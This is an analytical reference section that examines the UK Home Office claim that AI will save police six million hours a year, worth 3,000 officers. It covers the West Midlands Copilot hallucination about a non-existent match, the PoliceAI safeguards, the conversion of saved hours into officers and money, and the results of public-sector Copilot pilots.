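The law does not require a person to read every file, and the Attorney General's guidelines allow investigators to use search terms and samples when there is too much to read. But under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 and its code, a police disclosure officer must examine the relevant material, describe it to the prosecutor and certify that this has been done. The officer cannot pass that responsibility to a supplier. The planned legislation may let software write the descriptions, but an officer who must vouch for them will still want to check some against the files. The government has not said how many checks would be enough.

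Checking an AI-generated report from memory is less reliable than checking it against the source. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report. Errors in the report distorted what people remembered. Looking actively for mistakes and watching the body-camera footage each gave only partial protection. The participants had read about the incident rather than attended it, so officers may remember better. Still, it would be safer for officers to write down the main facts before opening the draft, which would reduce the time saved a little further.

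### The football match that never happened

In October 2025, West Midlands Police made an error with Microsoft's Copilot assistant that a few minutes of checking would have caught. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group, a council-led body that advises on public events, recommended that away supporters receive no tickets. After public criticism, the group agreed to reconsider on 24 October and asked the police for a written report.

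The report cited a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United on 9 November 2023 that never took place. One interviewee told inspectors that the claim came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination", according to a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to Mahmood (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*).

The invented match did not cause the original decision on 16 October, because the group relied on spoken briefings in which police had not mentioned it. It was later used to argue for keeping the ban. The match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report, and the only one he traced to AI. He thought confirmation bias had affected the force's judgement. People who expected trouble from the visiting fans had little reason to question a claim that supported their view. Cooke also found that some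 of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence staff.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told inspectors and MPs that the force had not used AI for the report. He later apologised to the Home Affairs Committee and said that the "erroneous result" had come from Copilot and not from a Google search, as Sky Sports' *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* reported. Guildford lost his job over the affair. The committee's own report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, published in February, found that Copilot had led to further inaccurate evidence, according to Harris (2026) in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*. In late August the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026), was still writing to the committee about its investigation of the force.

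By mid-January, Cooke's inspectors had collected about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews. Most of that work would have been necessary even without Copilot, because of the other mistakes. But a survey of time savings would have counted the minutes Copilot saved on a search and left out the hours that police, inspectors and MPs spent on the consequences. It also could not have measured the damage to public trust, which may matter more than the hours.

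A detective in Derbyshire is under criminal investigation over allegations that they told a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions, and several rape convictions are under review, according to Thorne. Nobody has been charged. If the allegations are true, the detective misused the software, so better accuracy would not have prevented it. Reopening even a few rape cases could use up the time saved on many routine files.

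### PoliceAI's safeguards

Besides subsidised training, the government's answer is to have PoliceAI test the tools before officers rely on them. Its laboratory will do this in a "sandbox", a separate environment where mistakes cannot affect a live case. The Home Office says the centre is also meant to set safeguards for Copilot in its first year.

Its head, Alex Murray, was responsible for the pause on AI-written court statements. Some forces had begun using commercial tools that nobody had properly assessed, both for these statements and for disclosure documents, according to *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements*, an article by the compliance-training company VinciWorks. Murray wants the technology to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*. He was right to intervene, and it is much easier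 to do so before a national rollout than after one. But "beyond reasonable doubt" doesn't specify how many errors per thousand pages are acceptable, and a laboratory would need that number to pass or fail a product.

Testing could also increase the net saving. If it showed that a tool rarely got dates wrong but often confused people's names, officers could concentrate on checking the names. In the 60-minute document example, halving the checking time would raise the net saving from 25 minutes to 37.5. For low-risk work such as sorting internal records, good test results might justify checking only a sample. That would not be enough for court evidence, because an error in a defendant's file could harm them even if the tool's average error rate were low.

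PoliceAI's public registry will describe each tool's purpose and risks, and what the force has done about those risks. This should help defence lawyers and researchers ask better questions. In June, the registry was not yet available and officials were still deciding what it should disclose. It may omit anything that forces could withhold under freedom of information law. The Home Office expects every chief constable to complete it and says it "will act" if they don't.

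Neither the registry nor the accuracy tests, as the Home Office describes them, would record how long officers spend checking. PoliceAI could measure this fairly easily in this year's pilots by logging when an officer opens a draft and when the officer approves it, as the Manchester researchers did. It could also count the files that prosecutors send back. In June the Home Office said it was still working out how to monitor and evaluate the centre.

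## Whether saved hours amount to 3,000 officers

Even if police save six million hours a year after checking and correcting the software's output, that equals 3,000 full-time workers only if each works 2,000 hours a year (6,000,000 ÷ 3,000). The Home Office used this rate without explaining it. It is equivalent to 50 weeks of 40 hours. *Improving productivity could create equivalent of 30,000 more police officers and staff* (Jacques, 2024) had used the same rate for a saving of 60 million hours, though that saving would have taken five years.

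On the next page of the white paper, Home Office officials used a different rate for redaction, assuming 20 shifts of 7.5 hours a month, or 1,800 hours a year. At that rate, six million hours would be the work of 3,333 people.

Both rates are higher than the number of hours an officer is available to work. The Police Federation (2023), the staff association for most officers, starts an inspector's year at 2,080 hours (52 weeks of 40 hours) and then subtracts bank holidays and annual leave. So 2,000 hours is close to an officer's total paid hours, including holidays.

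Police chiefs have an official figure for the hours an officer is available each year because they need one to bill football clubs and festivals for extra policing. Waters (2025), in *National Policing Guidelines on Charging for Police Services*, starts with 365 days and subtracts 104 rest days, 26 days of leave, 11 of sickness, 10 of training and 8 public holidays. That leaves 206 days of 7.25 hours, or 1,493.5 hours a year. The figure for civilian staff is 1,512 hours, based on 210 days, but the listed deductions leave 208 days, or 1,498 hours.

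The table shows how the claim changes with each rate. The figures in the last two columns are this reference's calculations, except for 3,000, which is the Home Office's figure.

| Hours counted per officer | Hours a year | Officers equal to six million hours | Hours needed to equal 3,000 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hours, before any leave | 2,080 | 2,885 | 6.2 million |
| White paper, for the six million | 2,000 | 3,000 | 6.0 million |
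| White paper, for redaction | 1,800 | 3,333 | 5.4 million |
| Police chiefs' available hours | 1,493.5 | 4,017 | 4.5 million |

The Home Office's conversion therefore gives a lower officer count. On the police chiefs' figure, the savings would still match the working time of 3,000 officers if a quarter of the promised hours never appeared. The chiefs have some reason to choose a low figure, since fewer hours mean a higher hourly charge, but even an officer who was never ill would be available for only 1,573 hours a year (this reference's calculation). The Home Office also subtracted absence, training and leave in an older parliamentary answer about the cost of an officer's time.

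A new recruit would also spend part of each shift on paperwork, so if existing officers could spend all the freed hours on patrol or investigation, those hours would equal even more recruits than the table shows. Converting hours into officers is the only step in the estimate where officials were clearly cautious.

### Four meanings of "equivalent to 3,000 officers"

The phrase could describe four different results, and a force would have to do something different to achieve each one.

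| Meaning | What a force would do | What would change in its records |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 more officers employed | Recruit them | Officer numbers and the pay bill rise |
| 3,000 existing officers moved | Close desk posts and give the officers other jobs | More officers in operational roles, same total |
| The same hours scattered among many people | Nothing | No change in posts, though some work may finish sooner |
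| Money saved | Cut overtime or employ fewer people | Spending falls |

Ministers have not promised to recruit anyone because of the saving, and officer numbers are falling. The 43 forces had 145,886 full-time equivalent officers on 31 March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026). That was 566 fewer than a year earlier and 1,859 fewer than at the peak in March 2024.

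Whether forces can move 3,000 officers to other work depends on how the saved time is distributed. A response officer who saves ten minutes of typing on each of six shifts has saved an hour, but she can't spend that hour on patrol because she never has it all at once. She may use the ten minutes to finish on time one day and to ring a victim back the next. Both are worth having, but they don't increase the number of officers on the street.

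A colleague's whole job might be to redact video. If software takes over most of that work and the force gives the rest to someone else, it can close the post and move him to a neighbourhood team. The team then gains about 1,500 hours a year, in full shifts.

A manager can sometimes combine scattered minutes into whole shifts. If 44 officers on the same shift each save ten minutes, together they save slightly more than one officer's working day (this reference's calculation). The manager could then send one officer out and divide that officer's desk work among the other 43. But the others must be able to take over that work, which is difficult when it consists of half-finished cases whose witnesses know a particular detective. The force must also change the roster, which the software does not do.

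Six million hours spread evenly over the whole paid workforce of 234,441 would be about seven and a half minutes a shift (this reference's calculation). The savings will be uneven. Tools for redaction, long CCTV searches and disclosure in large fraud cases probably save some people many hours each, while a tool that suggests how to classify a crime saves many people a few minutes. The Home Office has not said how much of the total it expects in blocks long enough to use for other work.

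### Officers and civilian staff

Officers make up 62% of the paid workforce. The rest are mostly civilian staff, plus about 7,300 police community support officers (PCSOs), who patrol but have fewer powers. If the savings were split in proportion to each group's size, officers would save about 3.7 million of the six million hours. That is the work of 1,870 officers at the Home Office's rate or 2,500 at the police chiefs' rate (this reference's calculations). The true split could be quite different, since it depends on who does the paperwork in each force.

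Saving civilian staff time can still put officers on the street indirectly. A staff member who no longer spends the day copying records could replace an officer in an administrative post, freeing the officer to return to operational duty. The government already accepts this reasoning for its neighbourhood policing programme. According to the National Audit Office, the government can pay forces to recruit civilians so that officers can move to neighbourhood teams.

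Forces have been putting more officers into support functions, such as training and human resources, where their number rose by 42% between 2019 and 2025. In 2025-26, forces could receive a share of £270 million only if they met their targets for officer numbers, so chief constables who needed to save money cut civilian staff and sometimes gave their jobs to officers. Such ring-fenced money was only about 4% of central government's police grant in 2024-25, according to the Institute for Government, but that was enough to influence staffing.

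Moving a quarter of the 12,100 or so officers in support roles would put 3,000 into operational work without any AI. The share of officers in such roles has risen from 6.6% in 2015 to 9.5% now, and returning to the 2015 share would move about 3,700 (this reference's calculations). The comparison with 2015 is rough, because the Home Office has since changed how forces record student officers. Someone would also have to do the work those officers left behind, and software could help with that.

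Mahmood's plan to replace the grant for officer numbers with money for neighbourhood policing is the best reason to expect chiefs to redeploy some of the time AI saves. A chief who frees an officer from a desk could then get money for the force by putting that officer on a neighbourhood team.

But the change also makes it easier to cut officer numbers. Officers are not legally employees, and a chief can't make them redundant, but 9,240 left the 43 forces in the year to March 2026. If forces didn't replace a third of them, they would lose about 3,000 posts (this reference's calculation). Some chiefs may feel they have little choice, because the National Police Chiefs' Council expects forces' combined budget deficit to reach £0.6 billion by 2028-29. The white paper doesn't stop a chief from using the saved time to manage with fewer officers.

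### New work that takes up the time

Police also have a backlog of work that could absorb the freed hours. The white paper puts the number of phones, computers and other devices awaiting forensic analysis at about 20,000. If software halves the time an analyst spends on each device, it makes sense to examine more of them. Each additional device may then produce evidence that a detective must read and disclose.

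Faster investigations can create more police work if they lead to more charges, because police then have to build more case files and send more officers to court. The National Audit Office expects higher police productivity to affect the rest of the justice system. It had earlier found that the Home Office did not fully understand such effects when recruiting 20,000 officers. The Home Office has since assessed its neighbourhood policing plans and expects no significant rise in charges, because it thinks the additional patrols will deter crime. That reasoning would not apply to software that helps detectives solve cases.

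Other demands on police time are unrelated to AI. One force told the auditors that safety training and a neighbourhood policing course would take 4,600 officer days in 2025-26. That is about 33,000 hours, or nearly a quarter of the force's share of the six million if it is of average size (this reference's calculation). Protests also rose, from 928 between June and August 2023 to 3,081 in the same months of 2025.

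A chief constable might therefore truthfully report a large saving in a year when residents saw fewer officers on patrol.

### Better investigations without more patrols

A defender of the claim can reply that the public can benefit from saved hours even if no officer goes on patrol. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software cuts the time a detective spends on an average case from 30 hours to 25. In 150 hours, the detective can then finish six cases instead of five. The detective has no spare time for patrol, but one more victim gets an investigation.

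This is a good argument. The *Policing Productivity Review* defined higher productivity as the same service at a lower cost or a better service at the same cost, and listed "more cases dealt with" among the uses of freed time. Victims have reason to want that, since the share not satisfied with the police rose from 28% in 2015-16 to 49% in 2024-25, according to the white paper. About 23,700 officers work in investigations, so the time of 3,000 more would add roughly an eighth to that capacity (this reference's calculation). That increase could matter more to victims of fraud or rape than a few extra patrols.

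The argument supports some of the government's wording better than the rest. In June Jones said she wanted officers' time "spent solving crimes and protecting our communities", which includes the work of the detective with six cases. The January press release's phrase "more police on the streets" doesn't describe that work.

Whether the saved hours would send officers "back to the frontline" is harder to judge. Official statistics count 115,764 officers, or 90.5%, as frontline, including those in roles the public never sees, such as detective work. By this definition, most of the officers who use the new tools are already on the frontline, so saving time can't return them to it. A detective who saves an hour on one case and spends it on another, for example, is doing frontline work throughout.

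If better investigations are the main benefit, hours saved are a poor measure of it. A force could instead report how many cases each detective completes, how long victims wait for a charging decision and how many files prosecutors send back.

### How large 3,000 is

Three thousand officers would be 2.1% of the current total, or about 70 in an average force. At the police chiefs' rate, the six million hours would be worth 2.8%. Since police work day and night, though, a force needs nearly six officers to keep one on duty at all times. If every freed hour went into patrol, there would be about 685 more officers out at any moment across England and Wales, or 16 in each force. (All the figures in this paragraph are this reference's calculations.)

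That improvement would be noticeable in a small town but hardly visible in London. It is also small compared with some other losses of police time. Officers take an average of 11 sick days a year, which adds up to about 11.6 million hours (this reference's calculation). Halving that would be very difficult, but it would free nearly as much time as the whole AI programme is supposed to.

The government's main promise on police numbers is 13,000 more people in neighbourhood policing by the end of this Parliament. By 31 March 2026 it had added 3,814, against a target of 3,011 for the first year. Neighbourhood teams then had 20,989 officers and PCSOs, including 472 still in training.

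Most of the increase came from moving people between roles. Only 1,206 of those already in neighbourhood roles were direct recruits from the previous year, and the total number of officers fell. Neighbourhood teams gained about 3,100 fully trained officers, but local policing overall, which also includes emergency response officers, lost about 2,400. The rest of local policing shrank by roughly 5,600 officers (this reference's calculation). Changes in how forces classify officers may explain some of that, but a force can meet the neighbourhood target while weakening another team.

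### Whether the freed hours count towards the 13,000

The Home Office counts people towards the target by the role in which they spend most of their time, so freed hours do not count in themselves. A response officer who gains two hours a week and spends them talking to shopkeepers is still counted as a response officer. An officer who moves from a redaction post to a neighbourhood team counts in full, whether AI made the post unnecessary or the force closed it to save money.

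In her written answer in June, Jones said technology would have "an important role in supporting" the neighbourhood programme but was "not a substitute for officers". She did not say how many of the 13,000 would come from AI.

Adding the 13,000 and the "equivalent of 3,000" together could count the same person twice, because an officer freed by AI might then join a neighbourhood team. At most, the programme might supply 3,000 of the 9,186 neighbourhood posts still to fill, or about a third (this reference's calculation). That would require every saving to free a whole officer or PCSO post, and every chief constable to use that post for neighbourhood policing.

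### What the hours are worth in money

Six million hours a year are worth about £124 million at £20.60 an hour, the rate implied by the Home Office's value for the redaction saving (this reference's calculation).

The time probably costs more than £20.60 an hour. Over 1,800 hours, that rate comes to about £37,000, which looks like salary without the employer's pension and national insurance contributions. Waters gives £59.45 an hour for a constable at time and a half, which implies about £40 at the ordinary rate, or £238 million for six million hours (this reference's calculations). In its older answer, the Home Office gave £36.51 an hour for constables and sergeants, including premises and training.

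At any of these rates, the hours would be worth much more than the £47 million a year the government is spending. Even at £20.60 an hour, the programme would need to free only about 2.3 million hours a year to match that spending (this reference's calculation). It could therefore miss its target by more than half and still be good value, as long as police used the time well and forces did not have to add much of their own money.

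The £124 million is the value of time that forces will still pay for, not cash they can spend. If an officer saves 100 hours of redaction and spends them investigating burglaries, the force's pay bill stays the same. The public gets more for its money, but the chief constable does not gain the £2,060 those hours are worth to spend on repairing a police station.

A cashable saving lowers spending. Police can make some with AI, for example by paying less overtime or hiring fewer outside translators. They can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave or by making civilian staff redundant. Civilian jobs are much easier to cut, so some of the staff time saved may not add to frontline policing, even indirectly.

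The Home Office's own plans blur this difference. It told the auditors it had identified up to £354 million of cashable savings between 2025-26 and 2028-29, including savings from using AI and automation to free officers' time for neighbourhood policing. But moving officers' time to neighbourhood policing does not reduce the pay bill. The auditors also saw a risk that concentrating on cashable savings could distract the department from longer-term improvements in productivity.

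A force can use each saved hour only once. Suppose software does the work of ten full-time officers. The chief constable moves four of them to neighbourhood teams and saves money by not replacing the other six when they retire. Both decisions may be sensible, but the force has redeployed only four of the ten officers.

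## What other UK public-sector AI pilots found

Six million hours a year is about 41 hours for each of the 145,886 police officers in England and Wales. That is ten minutes a shift at the white paper's 20 shifts a month, or 12 minutes on the police chiefs' count of 206 working days a year. These averages are this reference's calculations.

Civil servants elsewhere have reported saving much more than that. Most were testing Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid version of Microsoft's assistant, which drafts and summarises text in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Departments that relied on users' own estimates of the time saved got the highest figures, while those that compared users with other staff, or gave out licences at random, mostly got lower ones, though still above zero.

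### Twenty-six minutes a day

The best-known trial provided 20,000 Copilot licences across 12 public bodies, including the Home Office, from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The 7,115 users who answered a survey towards the end reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). About one in six noticed no clear saving.

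That average comes from users' own estimates, not from timed work. Users chose a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and analysts used the middle of each band, except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes. This cap was cautious, because some people may have saved more. But users had to guess how long a day's work would have taken without Copilot, which is hard when the work consists of dozens of small tasks. They also had a reason to give high estimates, since some 82% did not want to go back to working without the tool, and users might have lost their licences if the results were poor.

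The 26-minute figure comes only from the 36% of licence holders who replied to the survey. If the others saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 would be about nine minutes (this reference's calculation). That is too low, because around 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once in any 30-day period. Still, people who had stopped using it had little reason to answer the survey.

The Government Digital Service worked out that 26 minutes a day would come to 13 days over a full year, and Computer Weekly later reported the result as nearly two weeks for each civil servant. The annual figure assumes people keep using Copilot as much as they did in the first three months. By the end of the trial, the share using it had already fallen from its peak by 10% in Outlook and 5% in Word.

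The trial produced little evidence about how users spent the time they said they saved. More than 70% of users agreed that Copilot reduced the time they spent on searches and mundane tasks and let them do more strategic work. The organisers did not report whether anyone completed more cases or answered more letters. They warned that self-reported savings need to be read alongside research on "the true value of these metrics".

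### Two larger claims

A separate government trial gave AI coding assistants to technical staff, who reported saving 56 minutes a day. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* lists several problems that the trial's evaluators acknowledged. They surveyed people at the start, middle and end, but did not track the same individuals. Fewer people were available over Christmas. Users might have counted the same minutes under two tasks or been too optimistic. The evaluators still thought the results "strongly suggest" that the assistants are valuable, which seems fair. But writing code is one of the tasks AI does best, so the figure is a poor guide to how much time AI would save on police paperwork.

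NHS England has made the biggest commitment. It is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff, after a trial with 30,000 people reported that they saved 43 minutes a day each, according to Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*. If all 505,000 saved that much, the total would be about 362,000 hours a day, or 72 million hours over 200 working days, 12 times the police figure (this reference's calculations).

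That multiplication is right only if each of the 505,000 saves 43 minutes every day. In one Whitehall department, about 30% of licence holders used Copilot on an average working day. If NHS staff did the same, and saved 43 minutes only on the days they used it, the total would fall by about 50 million hours a year, to about 22 million (again this reference's calculation).

### Subtracting the work that Copilot created

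The Department for Business and Trade, the department with the 30% figure, tried harder than the others to work out what should count as a saving. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) describes its methods.

The department had 1,000 Copilot licences from October to December 2024. It gave about 70% to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. In November it asked all of them to keep a diary for a week, and 300 returned a usable one. For each task, users recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also recorded whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would normally have done the task.

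The evaluators counted time as a loss if someone spent it on output they threw away or on a task they did only because Copilot made it possible. The table shows the effect on some of the tasks.

| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | Hours saved after removing unused output and new work |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Analysing data | 2.0 | 0.6 |
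| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

Across all the diaries, the correction cuts the average saving by more than half, from about 56 minutes a working day to about 24 (calculated for this report from the rounded averages for each task). About half of the remaining saving came from drafting documents and taking meeting notes, which made up only a quarter of the tasks.

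The same correction would matter a great deal in policing. When TOEX software translated phone messages that no force would have paid a person to translate, detectives gained evidence but also had more to read. Under the department's rule, that reading time counts against the hours saved. The rule is harsh because it gives the new work no value, and a translated message that exposes a trafficker is worth far more than an unwanted picture for a slide. But it is the right rule for calculating how many hours the software freed.

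The diaries also have weaknesses. Volunteers were about twice as likely as randomly chosen staff to return one, and if everyone who did not return a usable diary saved nothing, the average saving across all 1,000 licences would be only about seven minutes a day (both figures are this reference's calculations). However, the volunteers and randomly chosen staff who replied were equally satisfied with Copilot, so the volunteers' enthusiasm may not have distorted the results much.

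### Eleven people and a clock

The Department for Business and Trade also observed six staff with Copilot and five without as they did short exercises, so that it did not depend entirely on staff estimates. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Exercise | Average time with Copilot | Average time without | Accuracy out of 5, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 and 2.5 |
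| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 and 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 and 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 and 2.7 |

The exercise had so few participants that one slow person could change any of these averages, and the evaluators treated it only as a supplement to the diaries. The Excel result still gives some reason to doubt self-reported savings. Diary keepers thought Copilot saved them more than half an hour on each piece of data analysis, but people in the exercise took longer with it and made more mistakes. Copilot users finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner, but the slides scored only 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, so someone would have had to redo much of the work.

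Summarising was the clear success, with a 70% cut in time and better accuracy (this reference's calculation). It is also the closest of the four tasks to what police want from case file and disclosure tools. But case files are usually longer and messier than office reports, and an error in summarising one could put the wrong person in prison.

Users spent less time than usual checking about half of their emails, but more time checking 30% of slide presentations and 29% of code reviews. Some 22% of diary keepers had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, and 43% had not. Those who had not may have encountered fewer errors or checked less carefully.

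### Looking for higher productivity

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive. The evaluators interviewed six colleagues without Copilot as a control group, and they had not noticed pilot participants getting more done. That is a small sample, however, and an office worker may not notice that a colleague spent an hour less writing a briefing.

Copilot may still have made staff more productive. The evaluators said that productivity gains were not a key aim of their study and that they had collected little data on them. To detect such gains, they would have needed to count something the department produces, such as briefings or replies to businesses, before and after staff got the tool.

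Some interviewees said they had spent the time on policy work or strategic thinking. Others had used it to attend training or take a walk at lunchtime. A walk may benefit an official, and an employer might be happy to pay for it, but it doesn't count as redeployed hours.

### Comparing users with non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) included similar staff without Copilot, unlike the business department's diaries and the 12-body survey. The department, which runs the benefits system, gave out 3,549 licences between October 2024 and March 2025. It then surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 unlicensed staff in similar areas and grades.

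When it asked users directly, 30% said Copilot saved them more than an hour a day, 33% said between half an hour and an hour, and 27% said less. These answers average 37 minutes a day using the midpoint method from the cross-government trial, or 28 minutes using the bottom of each band (both this reference's calculations). The choice of method therefore changes the estimate by nine minutes a day, nearly as much as the entire saving per officer in the police claim.

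For its main estimate, the department compared how long the two groups spent on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. After adjusting for grade, job, age and other differences, it concluded that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

The 19 minutes is the average of eight separate savings, which range from nine minutes on meeting notes to 26 on searching for information (this reference's reading of the department's definitions and results). Someone who made all eight savings in a day would save 155 minutes, but fewer than a third of users claimed to save even an hour. The most likely explanation is that people misjudged how long they spend on each task. The comparison is good evidence that users were quicker, but the 19 minutes is not a reliable measure of the time each of them gained in a day.

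The estimated saving was 10 to 12 minutes before the analysts adjusted for people's interest in AI, and 19 minutes afterwards. The increase was unexpected, since enthusiasts tend to exaggerate. The Department for Work and Pensions suggests that keen staff may spend longer on these tasks anyway, perhaps because they like to refine an email, so a simple comparison understates the time Copilot saved them.

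That is possible, but the department asked people how interested they had been in Copilot only after they had used it for months. Someone who has come to like a tool may misremember having wanted it from the start, so the adjustment could introduce an error instead of removing one. The department acknowledges this risk and that it has no measurements from before the trial. A cautious reader might prefer a range of 10 to 19 minutes to either figure alone.

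Of the users who saved time, 89% said they spent it on other work, and about 60% used some of it to improve the quality of their work or to plan. This is the best evidence from any of these pilots that saved time was put to other uses, but it is self-reported and does not include how many minutes users spent on each activity. In interviews, a few people said checking had used up the time saved. One had gone back through search results to see if they were relevant, and thought doing the whole job by hand would have worked better.

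The trial covered only central office staff and gave no licences to people who work with claimants in Jobcentres, so its results are more relevant to a police force's headquarters than to a response team.

### Giving out licences at random

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, dealt with the problem of enthusiasts more directly by allocating 3,000 licences at random. Users saved 2% to 3% of their working week, or about 60 minutes, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. HMRC adjusted this estimate for uneven use and because some kinds of people were more likely to answer surveys.

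Sixty minutes a week is 12 minutes a day, less than half of the 26 minutes reported in the cross-government trial, in which HMRC also took part. Random allocation matters because volunteers have usually thought of a use for the tool before they ask for it. People given licences at random may do little writing in their jobs or may not like AI, and a national programme has to include them. HMRC still relied on users to estimate their own savings, so 12 minutes may be too high.

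Training initially offsets some of the time saved. Computer Weekly reported that when HMRC later introduced Copilot more widely, it required staff to complete a 90-minute training session before they could have a licence. An employee who saves 60 minutes a week would recover that time in a week and a half (this reference's calculation), so the loss is very small if people keep using the tool.

The best measured evidence of Copilot's effect on working time comes from outside the UK public sector. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ran a six-month randomised trial with 7,137 office workers in 66 firms, using software logs rather than self-reports. Those who used Copilot spent two hours a week less on email, a cut of 17% (24 minutes a day over a five-day week, by this reference's calculation). They spent about the same time in meetings as before.

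This is close to what civil servants reported, so strict measurement does not always eliminate the saving. But email takes up only part of the day, and spending an hour less on it does not free a full hour if the worker spends some of that time reading Copilot's summaries elsewhere. Users also worked about 20 minutes a week less outside normal hours, which benefited them but gave their employers no additional working time.

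By contrast, the randomised trial of police reports in Manchester, New Hampshire, found no significant time saving. The difference is probably due more to the work than to the method. An office worker can use Copilot for the emails where it helps and ignore it for the rest. The New Hampshire officers had to write one kind of document, which had many fields the software did not fill in, and they were accountable for every sentence.

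### The results side by side

The pilots were not fully independent of each other. The business department, the benefits department and HMRC all took part in the cross-government trial, and the first two evaluated the same tool during some of the same months. Their results are more like several measurements of one experiment, and most of the variation comes from how the departments measured.

| Trial | Saving per working day | How the evaluators obtained it | Net of checking? | Evidence that people redeployed the time |
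|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants, government | 56 minutes | Self-reported | Unclear | Unclear |
| Copilot, NHS England | 43 minutes | Trial's reported average | Unclear | Unclear |
| Copilot, 12 public bodies | 26 minutes | Self-reported, no comparison group | Depends on what each user counted | Over 70% agreed they did more strategic work |
| Copilot, business department | About 24 minutes (this reference's calculation) | Self-reported diaries, less unused output and new work | Probably, since users gave the time for the whole task | No robust evidence of higher productivity |
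| Copilot, benefits department | 19 minutes, or 10 to 12 before adjusting for interest in AI | Self-reported times, users against non-users | Partly | 89% of those who saved time said they did other work |
| Copilot, HMRC | About 12 minutes | Self-reported, licences allocated at random | Unclear | Unclear |
| Copilot, 66 firms | 24 minutes less on email | Activity logs, randomised | No, covers email only | Some of it went to shorter hours |

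None of the government figures in the table comes from a randomised trial that measured time saved. In the UK, only the business department had someone other than the user time the work, in an exercise with 11 people.

### What ten minutes a shift would take

The police claim is among the smallest on this scale. The saving per officer is less than half of what the cross-government trial found and slightly below HMRC's figure. Six million hours is about 1.7% of the hours the whole police workforce works in a year, by this reference's calculation, compared with 2% to 3% at HMRC.

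But the pilots' figures are averages for people who had the tool, nearly all of whom worked at desks, whereas the police claim is a total for the country. The total reaches six million hours only if the average saving across all officers is ten minutes, including those who work on firearms teams, in custody suites or on motorcycles. If half of the officers save nothing, the other half must save an average of 20 minutes.

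The table shows how many people would have to use AI on every shift to free six million hours, at the savings other public bodies have reported. It assumes 206 working days a year. All the figures except the reported savings are this reference's calculations.

| Saving per user per shift | Users needed | Share of the police workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 43 minutes (NHS England) | 41,000 | 17% |
| 26 minutes (12 public bodies) | 67,000 | 29% |
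| 19 minutes (benefits department) | 92,000 | 39% |
| 12 minutes (HMRC) | 146,000 | 62% |

Saving six million hours a year looks easy if police save as much time per user as the NHS figure implies, but at HMRC's rate they would need almost exactly as many users as there are officers in England and Wales.

A rough guess at the number of people who might benefit falls between these extremes. Forces have about 81,000 civilian staff, 23,700 officers in investigations and 12,100 in support roles, or about 117,000 people in all. If only they benefited, each would have to save about 15 minutes a shift to reach six million hours a year (this reference's calculations). That is more than HMRC found and less than the benefits department's main estimate. Many response officers also write a good deal, so the number who benefit could be higher. But the civilian staff include people who answer 999 calls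 or look after prisoners, and they may have little use for a drafting tool.

So the pilots suggest that AI could plausibly save six million hours if most people with paperwork use it regularly. But regular use was limited in the business department, where two thirds of licence holders used Copilot in an average week and only 30% on an average working day, even though most had volunteered. If police staff behaved the same way, the 117,000 would need to save about 50 minutes on each day they used the tools (this reference's calculation), and only the coding assistants saved more than that.

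The Copilot pilots may be a poor guide to the police programme, because Copilot saves a few minutes on many small tasks, while most of the police tools are supposed to save hours on a few large ones. If the Home Office's estimate for redaction is right, software cuts the work on an hour of video from nine hours to 3.6. An officer who redacted one such video a month would save about 65 hours a year, well over the average of 41 that the claim requires (this reference's calculation). A few heavy users could therefore make up for many people who save nothing.

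Specialist tools would also save time in longer blocks, which are easier to redeploy. But the Home Office expects only one million hours from redaction, so these tools would have to do equally well on several other tasks to reach six million. Otherwise, forces would need a general assistant like those civil servants have been testing, and ministers have not included one in the claim.

### How departments use the figures

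Some of the clearest criticism of these savings has come from inside government. The Department for Work and Pensions pointed out that both earlier Copilot evaluations relied on users' own reports and had no formal comparison group. The Department for Business and Trade thought it needed more work to judge value for money, and was still doing that work when it published its results. The National Audit Office made much the same criticisms of police forces.

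People who announce a figure tend to leave out the caveats given by those who calculated it. The 26-minute figure was a survey average published with a warning, but it was announced as "nearly two weeks" a year for civil servants in general. The police estimate lost its caveats in the same way between January and June.

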